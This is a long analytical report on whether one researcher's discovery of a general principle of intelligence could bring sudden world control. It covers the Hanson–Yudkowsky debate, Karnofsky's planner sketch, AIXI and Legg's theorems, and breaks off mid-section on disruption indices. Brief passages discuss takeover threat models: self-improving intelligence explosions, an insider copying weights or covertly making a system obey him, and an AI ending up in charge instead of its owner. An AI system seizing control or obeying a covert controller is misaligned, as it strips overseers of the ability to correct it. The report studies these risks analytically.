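# Whether One Researcher's Discovery of a General Principle of Intelligence Could Bring Sudden Control of Large-Scale Outcomes

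## The scenario and the five conditions it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do, from proving theorems to running a company. In an older forecast of how AGI will arrive, one person or a small group works out how intelligence operates in general, writes a program from that understanding, and soon afterwards has power over events on the scale of nations or the whole world. Most forecasts instead involve large firms, enormous data centres and products that improve gradually over a long period. Researchers have argued about versions of the older forecast since at least 2008. Many people who work on AI safety today think the course of AI has already proved it wrong, though a few still expect something close to it.

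### Algorithms, learned content and compute

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions, such as long division, that turns an input into an output. A program is an algorithm running on a machine, which uses time, memory and energy. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote algorithms that did the task directly. In machine learning, they write an algorithm that learns, and training means running it on data. Training produces learned content. In a present-day language model, this content is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned about subjects such as French grammar, chess openings or tax law. The same learning algorithm produces different content when trained on different data.

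Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A general principle of intelligence would be a discovery about the algorithm, and it might fit on a few pages. A program written from it would start out much like a newborn child, who has the human machinery for learning but cannot speak a word. The program's author would still have to find the data and compute to train it.

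### The basement

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how abruptly AI would take off in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Near the end of the written exchange, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's claim as he understood it, which was that someone might soon find a design that lets a single AI grow within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

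Yudkowsky disowned the figures. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a jump of two to six orders of magnitude, then more once the AI had advanced nanotechnology. But he kept the core of the scenario, writing that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. He also thought a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it at first.

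In his live debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called this scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. A team much like the AGI start-ups of the day combines some new deep insights with other scientists' published work and builds an AI in a basement that can reprogram itself. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about ten insights and "definitely not one", so a forecast that rests on a single discovery is bolder than that of the scenario's best-known advocate. Hanson, who sees intelligence as a vast stock of parts, compared the scenario to Captain Nemo inventing the submarine on his island. He granted that there was a small chance of it and that somebody ought to be working on that possibility.

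### Karnofsky's program

The version of the scenario that best fits a lone discoverer came from a sceptic, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2011 he was trying to judge the value of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. He discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought highly of the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records the call and the six weeks of emails that followed.

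Karnofsky started with arithmetic. Once people had worked out how to get a computer to do sums, computers passed humans at sums practically overnight. The computers carried out a procedure that humans already understood, faster and with fewer mistakes, and didn't need to rewrite their own code. Karnofsky then supposed that people came to understand equally well how to get from data to predictions, which he thought they would probably do by working out which prediction method the human brain uses. They could then run a "pure" form of that method, free of the brain's distractions, on much better hardware and with far more data than any person could take in. The result would predict far better than humans as soon as someone switched it on.

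He sketched the program in a few lines of code. It begins by turning the owner's request into a score for outcomes. Then it goes through a list of possible actions one at a time, predicts what each would lead to, scores the prediction and remembers the best action so far. At the end it reports the winner. In symbols:

a* = the action a in the list A that makes U( f(a, D) ) largest

Here D is the fixed body of data, f the prediction function, U the score that represents what the owner wants, and a* the action the program recommends. The program has no step that carries out the action. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which gives a route and lets the user add conditions but leaves the driving to the user. He and Tallinn never agreed on whether such a program would be safe in itself, but both thought it dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it the most likely form of "basement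 AI", meaning AI that gives a decisive advantage to whoever switches it on a day before anyone else.

According to Karnofsky, only the prediction function, f, had to do anything beyond the abilities of the people and computers of 2011. This seems to underestimate the difficulty. A plan with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ variants, and a machine that made a billion predictions a second would need about three thousand years to go through them. Picking out the few plans worth predicting takes a good deal of intelligence, and the sketch has no function for it, so a builder whose principle covered only prediction would still have a second hard problem to solve.

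Karnofsky instead expected teams of people with narrower AI tools to make the whole discussion obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He expected the program if AGI came too suddenly for that. He also took seriously the possibility that the entire framework was wrong and would look silly in fifty years.

### Two later versions

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met for a day with Karnofsky, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, Yudkowsky asks whether a system could still go wrong if it worked exactly as its designers wanted and was as transparent as they liked. Karnofsky answers that it obviously could, if the wrong person got hold of it and wanted the wrong things.

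The group's few short remarks on secrecy bear on the lone-researcher scenario. Muehlhauser feared that any published theory of how to build a safe AGI would also help people build an unsafe one, and that somebody would do so. Yudkowsky said he could not imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a safe AGI but nobody had known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Both assumed that such knowledge spreads and that people use it quickly. If that is true, a small group with the right idea is more alarming, but also less likely to remain the only one with it for long.

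The scenario then went out of fashion as large language models, and the large companies behind them, took over the field. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, revived it in June 2025. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out and that language models lack. He also thinks a small group could take this algorithm from its first impressive results to far beyond human ability in two years at most. In his account the speed does not depend on a system rewriting itself, which brings him closer to Karnofsky than to Yudkowsky. Unlike in the lone-discoverer story, he expects the AI rather than its owner to end up in charge, and he expects tens of thousands of people around the world to be able to train such a system once they know the method.

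### What counts as a case

With versions this different in circulation, the terms need some care.

A general principle of intelligence is a compact account of how to learn, predict and choose well across many domains, which someone could use to build a working system. A complete theory of how the brain predicts, together with an account of how to pick actions worth considering, would qualify. The rules of arithmetic do not qualify, however fast computers apply them, because they only help with calculation. Bayes nets, which represent causes and effects as a graph of probabilities, also fall short. They were Yudkowsky's favourite example of a deep insight and apply almost everywhere, but nobody can build a mind out of them alone.

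The term "lone researcher" covers two friends working with savings and some rented computers. It does not cover a scientist at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable systems of its time) who tries the same idea on her employer's machines, because she relies on the firm's hardware and the firm can see what she is doing.

How long a takeoff lasts only partly determines whether it is sudden. By Karnofsky's account, Tallinn had used "hard takeoff" on the phone to mean a takeoff that leaves people no time to react. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before. Both were right, because a two-year rise is sudden if it stays secret but not if it is visible throughout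 to rivals and governments that can do something about it.

Control of large-scale outcomes means being able to settle what happens to nations, or to the world, against the will of others. A person who could force a nuclear-armed state to give up a policy would have it. The most extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Influence alone is not control. The ideas of Douglas Engelbart, Hanson's test case, changed how the world works but gave him no control over it. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computing tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

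### Five conditions and their product

For the scenario to come true, all of the following must hold:

1. A general principle of intelligence exists (E).
2. One person, or a group of a few, finds it first (F).
3. The finder can build a working system from it with the money, data and compute within reach (B).
4. Nobody else has an equally capable system before the finder has made use of the lead (L).
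5. The lead turns into control of large-scale outcomes (C).

The probability of the whole is then

P(scenario) = P(E) × P(F | E) × P(B | E, F) × P(L | E, F, B) × P(C | E, F, B, L)

where the upright bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whatever the facts turn out to be. The trouble starts when someone drops the bars, estimates each condition on its own and multiplies the results. That is valid only if the conditions are independent of one another, and these are not. How simple the principle is, for one thing, affects nearly all of them.

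Some invented numbers show the effect. Take it that a principle exists and that it is equally likely to be simple or intricate:

| If the principle is | One person finds it first | The finder can build it | Others stay behind long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| intricate | 2% | 5% | 60% |
| average of the two | 21% | 42.5% | 35% |

Multiplying the average chances of finding and building the principle gives about 9%. Calculating the combined chance for each kind of principle and then averaging gives the correct figure, about 16%. It is higher because a principle simple enough for one person to find is usually simple enough for one person to build. Including the chance that others stay behind reverses the error. Multiplying the averages now gives about 3%, but the correct figure is 1.6%, because a lone researcher who succeeds has almost certainly found a simple principle,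 which others would soon find or copy. The numbers are made up, but both effects are real, and any estimate of the scenario must account for them.

Tallinn saw the same problem on the other side of the debate. In June 2011 he restated Karnofsky's position as three claims joined by AND: the first AGI would be a program of the reporting kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of a different kind. As Tallinn read him, Karnofsky gave all three together a probability of 99% or more. Tallinn gave them less than 10% because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view, but perhaps close enough.

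The remark is a fair warning to anyone who puts the scenario at 99%, since each extra condition can only lower the total probability or leave it unchanged. But the number of conditions doesn't determine how far the probability falls. Five independent conditions at 50% each have a joint probability of about 3%, but if the last four nearly follow from the first, the joint probability is almost 50%. A critic can also make any forecast look absurd by splitting it into enough steps and assigning each a 50% chance.

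### Scenarios that resemble it

The product covers one route to sudden power, and a low figure for it leaves the other routes where they were.

In the best known of these, the system rewrites itself. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than its makers at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's basement scenario depended on this, since the people in it need only enough insight to start the process, and the machine makes the remaining improvements. In Karnofsky's version, people have to understand the whole method themselves, and the advantage comes from hardware and data.

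Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about which was more likely. Tallinn thought it easier to use early versions of a program to build later ones. Karnofsky answered that learning by trial and error suits chess because a computer can simulate the entire game, whereas learning general intelligence that way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the world. He added that the strong chess programs he knew of relied more on algorithms people had written than on learning from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero overturned that last point in 2017 by reaching superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself, but Karnofsky's argument about simulating the world does not depend on it.

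In practice the two scenarios can combine. Tallinn pointed out that the owner of a predictor could ask it for improvements to its own code and install them. If a lone researcher's program becomes powerful only after many rounds of this, the original principle explains how its rise began, but the rest is due to self-improvement.

A company insider who seizes a frontier system does not need to discover or build anything. An engineer who copies the weights, or secretly makes the system obey him, takes over whatever lead the company had. His chances depend on who has access, what his colleagues notice and whether he can find computers to run the system, not on whether a general principle of intelligence exists.

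Misuse of a public system is even further from this scenario. A person who talks a commercial chatbot into helping with a weapon has the same tool as millions of other customers, including the people whose job is to stop him, and the provider can close his account. He may still do enormous harm, but even starting an epidemic would not give him control over what the survivors do next.

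## Whether there is a general principle to find

Mathematicians have had an exact description of a perfect learner since the 1960s, and of a perfect decision-maker since about 2000. Each fits on a page, but neither has given anyone power, because no computer can carry it out. So a theory of intelligence can be general, compact and correct and still be of no practical use to its finder, and the first of the five conditions depends on what kind of theory there is to find.

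### Ideal, explanation and recipe

Chess illustrates the difference. Perfect play takes only a few lines to define. A player has a winning position if some move leaves the opponent in a losing one, and a losing position if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Checkmate counts as lost, and any remaining position is a draw. In principle, anyone could work back from the finished games to the opening, but there are far too many positions. Psychologists have a different kind of theory, that grandmasters read a board largely by recognizing familiar groups of pieces. It explains a lot about grandmasters, but someone who wanted to beat one would need a chess program instead.

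A theory of intelligence can define the ideal, explain the minds that already exist, or give a recipe for building one. Only a recipe gives its finder a system, so the lone researcher needs one, and it must be compact. The other two kinds of theory may lead to a recipe, since engineers can approximate an ideal, and a programmer could turn a complete explanation of the brain into a simulation that did whatever the brain does. But the approximation may be too slow to use, and the explanation may leave out parts the simulation needs.

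### A perfect predictor

The best-developed ideal begins with an old problem in prediction, that any set of observations fits more than one theory. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an example from intelligence tests. Nearly everybody continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the place in the sequence, also fits those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor.

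In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. He treated every theory as a computer program that writes out a sequence of 0s and 1s, and gave each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The weight of an observed sequence x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so their weights never add up to more than 1. For someone who has seen x, the probability that the next digit is 0 is

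M(x0) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) )

with x0 standing for x followed by a 0, and x1 for x followed by a 1.

This example assumes that only three programs produce the digits 010101. Their lengths are invented, and the full sum would include infinitely many programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 01 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 64/66 | 0 |
| write 010101, then only 1s | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 1/66 | 1 |
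| write 010101, then only 0s | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 1/66 | 0 |

The programs that continue with a 0 hold 65 of the 66 shares, so the probability of a 0 is about 98.5%. If a 0 comes, the program that switches to 1s drops out, and the odds are 64 to 1 that the digit after that is a 1. If a 1 comes instead, only the program that switches to 1s is left, and it determines all later predictions, however unlikely it looked at the start. A program drops out only when it predicts a digit wrongly, no matter how complicated it is.

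*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists fast convergence and strong error bounds among the attractions of this model. To derive a simple bound of this kind, suppose that someone always bets on the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less and can never fall below the weight of the true program, which is 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. There can therefore be at most ℓ wrong bets, even if the sequence never ends. For example, if a thousand-bit program generated the sequence, there would be at most a thousand wrong bets.

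### A perfect agent

Prediction alone does not affect the world. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. In his set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. Always guessing "one" wins half the time if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better.

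Hutter's ideal agent, which he named AIXI, follows this rule:

π* = the policy π that makes the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q) over all programs q largest

A policy π is a complete rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each q is a program that might be the agent's environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and V(π, q) is the total reward the policy would collect over the agent's lifetime if q were the real environment. As observations come in, they rule out the programs that contradict them, as in the table.

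AIXI's rule has much the same structure as the few lines of code in which Karnofsky sketched his program. Both predict what each option leads to, score the result, and keep the best option. AIXI uses Solomonoff's formula for the prediction function, which Karnofsky left blank. His sketch also didn't address how to pick out the few plans worth predicting, but AIXI doesn't need to do this because it considers every possible policy.

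Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The environments μ are all the ones that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion 0s has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random-looking string of the same length has a very high one.

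AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one of infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations. They were unsure how a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so a person might not score far above some learning algorithms. If so, human ability depends a good deal on being suited to the human world, and a theory of ideal agents would not provide that fit.

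Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated exactly what those problems are. He proposed AIXI as the missing definition.

### Why nobody can run it

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs produce x. Some programs run for a very long time before they write a digit and others loop for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart. If one runs all programs side by side, the running total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can ever tell how far below M(x) it still is. The measure built on M(x) has the same limitation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable" and estimate it instead.

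Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each of them t steps per decision, so the computation per decision grows as t × 2^l. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text. A machine that did 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about forty thousand years to run each of them for a single step.

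In 2011 a group that included Veness and Hutter got a scaled-down AIXI to learn noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. They replaced the set of all programs with a narrow family of statistical models, which made the agent practical but removed most of its generality.

### What Legg proved about simple predictors

The lone researcher would still benefit if some other theory kept Solomonoff's elegance and could run on a real machine. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether one exists. He set a lenient test, allowing predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counting a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

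His proof starts with a spoiler. Take any computable predictor, ask it for the first digit, and write down the opposite. Ask for the second digit, write down the opposite again, and so on. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step. Yet the program that writes the sequence consists of little more than the predictor itself and an instruction to flip its answer. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than it is. It follows that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

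K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the complexity of the predictor and c is a constant that does not depend on n. A simple predictor cannot master all moderately complex sequences. Legg extended the result to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict their rewards.

Another theorem in the paper limits theoretical work even more. Above a certain level of complexity, which Legg put at around 1,000 bits (only about 125 characters of text), no proof within a given system of axioms can establish that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level. Such programs exist, but nobody can find them by mathematics alone. Legg concluded that beyond some point, general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

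In the same paper, Legg describes a short predictor that gets around this problem. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the digits so far, and copies the next digit from the first of them in a fixed order. It eventually learns every sequence for which some program can write the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n from some point on. The sequences it fails to learn take so long to produce that nobody will ever encounter them, and tides, sentences and share prices do not seem to be among them.

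This predictor is too slow to be useful. After fifty digits, it would need up to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to predict the next one. A fast predictor can still be defeated, because flipping its answers produces a sequence that it always gets wrong and that can be generated almost as fast as the predictor runs. Ciphers come close to being a real-life case. A good cipher is a short, fast program, and cryptographers believe that no fast method can predict its output without the key. Legg's results therefore rule out a simple, fast learner that is good at everything, but not one that is good at the patterns people care about.

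### What no free lunch excludes

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready published results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every conceivable world counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. For example, exactly half of all possible continuations of the binary string 010101 start with a 0. For every world in which learning from the past works, there is another in which it fails. Legg and Hutter give an example of such a failure. A stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "yes or no?" about each, and whoever says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but in the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who does.

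The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learning method that is best in every possible world, but the researcher in this scenario needs only one that works in the actual world. The theorems average over all possible data, which is almost entirely noise, since fewer than one binary sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Photographs, languages and the motions of planets all have much shorter descriptions. People learn about them successfully, so the world has enough order for at least one kind of learner.

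A subtler version of the problem affects the ideal itself, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a language could be designed in which "write 010101, then only 1s" is a one-bit command, which would reverse the prediction from the table. Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the Legg–Hutter measure, and argued that the measure is unbiased only if the choice of language is restricted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

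Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), goes further and offers a rival principle. Bennett argues that a theory's success on new cases depends on what the theory does, not on how simply it is written down. He concludes that a learner should prefer the theory that constrains the world least, rather than the shortest one. In his experiments, this rule generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of a preference for simplicity. Bennett is close to the lone researcher in the scenario, since he paid for most of the work from his savings, but so far he has produced proofs and experiments rather than a general system.

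### The case for a compact recipe

The theorems don't settle the question, and the best evidence that a recipe exists is the human brain. Byrnes argues that this recipe is also fairly simple, starting from the anatomy of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The cortex consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and the wiring is similar throughout, including in the areas that handle sight, speech and planning. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out blank and accounts for most of what is special about human intelligence.

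Experiments on ferrets are consistent with this idea. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

Evolution also had little time. The human and chimpanzee lineages split some six or seven million years ago, and there are only about 35 million single-letter differences between the chimpanzee genome and the three billion letters of the human genome. Most of those differences probably have no effect on the brain. Natural selection can't have built separate organs for algebra, contract law and rocketry in that time, and there was no selection pressure to do so. Yet, as Byrnes points out, one brain design has produced farming, science, computers and spacecraft. A person can also learn to control an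 unfamiliar robot within hours.

Machine learning provides another kind of evidence. Twenty years ago, translation, speech recognition, computer vision and the prediction of protein shapes each had their own specialists and methods. Today the leading systems in all four fields are layered networks of adjustable weights. Engineers train them by measuring the error on some examples, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeating. The procedure takes a page or two to write down, and most of these fields have not needed a theory of their own.

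### The case for many parts

Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of tools, few of them fully general. He gave his reasons in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. He said that most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones, and that organisms and industries improve through many small changes, though professors like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and big ideas usually need many smaller ones around them before they work. He thought that several modest improvements to the brain had given humans language and culture, with no clear change in its architecture. He also doubted that anyone could yet reproduce all the messy little things an insect does, even with an insect's worth of hardware.

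Hanson also said that the most-cited papers in every academic field account for a relatively small share of all citations, and concluded that progress doesn't come in a few very large advances. This is weak evidence because citations measure attention, and a paper that made a machine ten times more capable would not necessarily get ten times as many citations.

Developments since 2019 have supported his claim about pace better than his claim about structure. Much of the progress of language models has come in steps, as companies added data and computing power. But specialized tools have become less important, because the same model can now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, jobs that used to need separate programs. Hanson's forecast in the interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away also looks much less likely to be right than it did then.

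He has a good answer about structure, though. Nobody writes the tools by hand any more, but the weights of a large model still contain a vast stock of particular facts and tricks, which the model had to learn in training. If most of the capability lies in this learned content, discovering the learning algorithm need not make anyone powerful, however short the algorithm is.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, objects to the idea of a single quantity called intelligence. Scott Aaronson published Pinker's case, with his own reply, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he compares the resulting score to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars, which doesn't explain how an engine works. He considers search, pattern-matching and the training of networks real mechanisms worth studying.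 He likens the word "superintelligence" to "superpower", since anyone can imagine Superman but no branch of physiology will explain how to become him. He added that what progress there had been on self-driving cars came from ingenuity applied to driving, not from building a machine with a high IQ.

Aaronson answered with the example of the general-purpose computer. One device now plays music, sends letters, keeps a diary and does difficult sums, though a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have found it absurd to suppose that a single superpower lay behind all these tasks.

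Pinker's point about test scores is sound, but the argument from the brain doesn't rely on them. Aaronson's analogy is a good reply to the charge that generality makes no sense, but it also supports Hanson's position. Turing found a simple general principle when he described the universal computer in a few pages in 1936, but it didn't give him control over large-scale outcomes. The universal computer became useful through decades of hardware development and millions of programs, each of which somebody had to write.

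Current systems' need for large amounts of data seems at first to support Hanson's side. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) reports that language models train on the order of ten trillion words, whereas a person encounters about a hundred million. A human would need some 240,000 years to read as much as a model is trained on. Several network designs quite unlike the transformer, the design behind most language models, perform about as well with the same data and computing power, which suggests that most of the ability comes from the data and the scale.

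Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion. If children manage with a hundred-thousandth of the text, he argues, a much better learning algorithm must exist, and researchers are using data to make up for not having it. He thinks this algorithm would also need far less computing power. He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children with no shared language created among themselves, with grammar that nobody had given them. The sceptic can answer that children learn from a great deal besides words, because they can see, touch and try things out, and have teachers who choose what to show them. Ganguli grants some of this, but he doubts that more video of ordinary scenes and objects would explain how people got from Newton to Einstein in about ten generations.

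The human brain is weaker evidence for a compact recipe for intelligence than it seems. The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, or more than a thousand novels, which is easily enough to specify a brain with thousands of separate built-in tricks. The short time since the split from chimpanzees limits how much evolution has added since then, but it was adding to tricks that had accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Hanson can accept the whole argument from the chimpanzee and still hold that human intelligence comes mostly from the older tricks.

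Ganguli stresses that the cortex works together with the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the cerebellum, each of which has its own learning rules. Even if the cortex runs one algorithm, someone building a mind may need several more, and a way to connect them.

Neuroscientists have searched for the algorithm of the cortex for decades and have produced dozens of contradictory theories of what its layers do. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. His example is the confusion over cause and effect in statistics, which lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others offered a fairly simple framework. A simple answer could therefore still exist, but a long search without success is some evidence for a complicated one.

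Some recipe for intelligence almost certainly exists, because genes and childhood together produce minds. There seems to be perhaps an even chance that a compact learning algorithm could acquire most human competence from experience. The success of one training method in so many fields is stronger evidence for this than brain anatomy is, because people have written that method down and used it. It is much less likely that the algorithm would be enough without a great deal of content and built-in drives to direct its learning.

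### What theorists of deep learning offer

Layered networks already work, so a theory of why they do might turn out to contain the principle. Ganguli, a physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford, surveys the attempts at such a theory that borrow from physics. They have explained some puzzles. Training a network resembles walking downhill in fog, and it was long unclear why the walker doesn't get stuck in the first hollow. The reason seems to be the number of directions. Suppose that at a flat spot the ground is equally likely to rise or fall along each direction. With two directions, one flat spot in four is a hollow, and with twenty, about one in a million is. A large network has billions of directions, so there is nearly always a way down until the walker is close to the bottom.

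Other work concerns scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's error falls as it gets more data. In its simplest form,

error = c × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data and c and α are constants that researchers read off from experiments. If α is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by about a fifth. Engineers planned very expensive training runs around such curves before anyone could say why they held. Ganguli writes that a theoretical explanation of the data law for language models has emerged only recently. Theorists have also begun to account in numbers for the originality of diffusion models, which produce pictures by turning noise into order step by step.

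All of this work is about explaining existing minds, in this case artificial ones. A theorist who can derive α knows how quickly today's method improves, but does not necessarily know a better one. The 2025 work on Occam's razor and on Bennett's alternative to it is about the ideal. Ganguli believes much more efficient learning is possible, but he suggests many ways to get there: learners that choose their own data, carefully ordered lessons, learning from others, a brain-like division into modules, and hardware that tolerates errors. He hopes for a unified science of intelligence but still expects the improvements to come from many sources.

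Explanations do sometimes lead to working methods, as happened with diffusion models. In a single 2015 paper, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues, including Ganguli, described a general method drawn from the physics of how order decays into disorder. The pictures it first produced were small and blurry, and it took about five more years and the work of other groups before they rivalled those of the best existing methods.

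## Whether one person could find it first

Solomonoff and Hutter each worked out their formulas alone, while several groups developed diffusion models. A general principle of intelligence could be found either way, but the scenario requires one person, or a few, to find it before any large laboratory does. Papers and patents name the people behind them, so they provide a record of how often individuals or small groups make discoveries first in science generally.

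### The record of papers and patents

In a 2007 paper, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University counted the names on 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million US patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because the share of papers written by teams also rose in mathematics, from 19% at the start of the period to 57% at the end.

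They also found that in 1955 the average team paper in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper, and by 2000 it received 2.1 times as many. But the scenario requires only one enormous success, however many attempts fail, so solitary work could be worse on average and still be the more likely source of the principle. In the 1950s, solo papers were more likely than team papers to get no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. By 2000, however, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

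That ratio gives a rough idea of how often a solo author is behind a breakthrough. If s is the share of papers with one author, and a team paper is r times as likely to be a breakthrough, then the share of breakthroughs by solo authors is

s / ( s + r × (1 − s) )

If one paper in five has a single author and r is 6.3, this comes to about 4%. The figure covers all solo authors together, which is the right comparison because the scenario doesn't depend on which of them succeeds.

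The 4% figure is only a starting point. Wuchty and his colleagues counted any two authors as a team, but this report treats two friends with rented computers as a lone researcher, so the figure leaves out some relevant people. It also includes many people who don't fit the report's definition, because most solo authors have a university or company paying them. A general principle of intelligence would also be a far rarer find than nearly all of the thousands of papers that reach 1,000 citations, and nobody has useful statistics on discoveries of that size.

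Patent data show a similar pattern. Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming studied over half a million patented inventions in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010) and found that lone inventors had more of the very poor results and fewer of the very good ones. Researchers had tended to assume that working alone led to more of both. Singh and Fleming attribute the difference to colleagues, who weed out bad ideas early and bring in knowledge that allows new combinations. The disadvantage was greatest for inventors with no organization behind them, like the lone researcher in the scenario.

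A later study, *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2021), challenged the view that teams are always better at producing breakthroughs. It found that a lone inventor who has collaborated with others can outperform a team on inventions that don't split into separate parts. A short learning algorithm could well be such an invention, since a change to one line may affect all the rest. If so, a lone discoverer is more likely to be someone who spent years in good laboratories and then left than someone who has always worked alone.

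### The argument over small teams

A much-cited paper may only refine what everybody already believed. To pick out the papers that do more, researchers use a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

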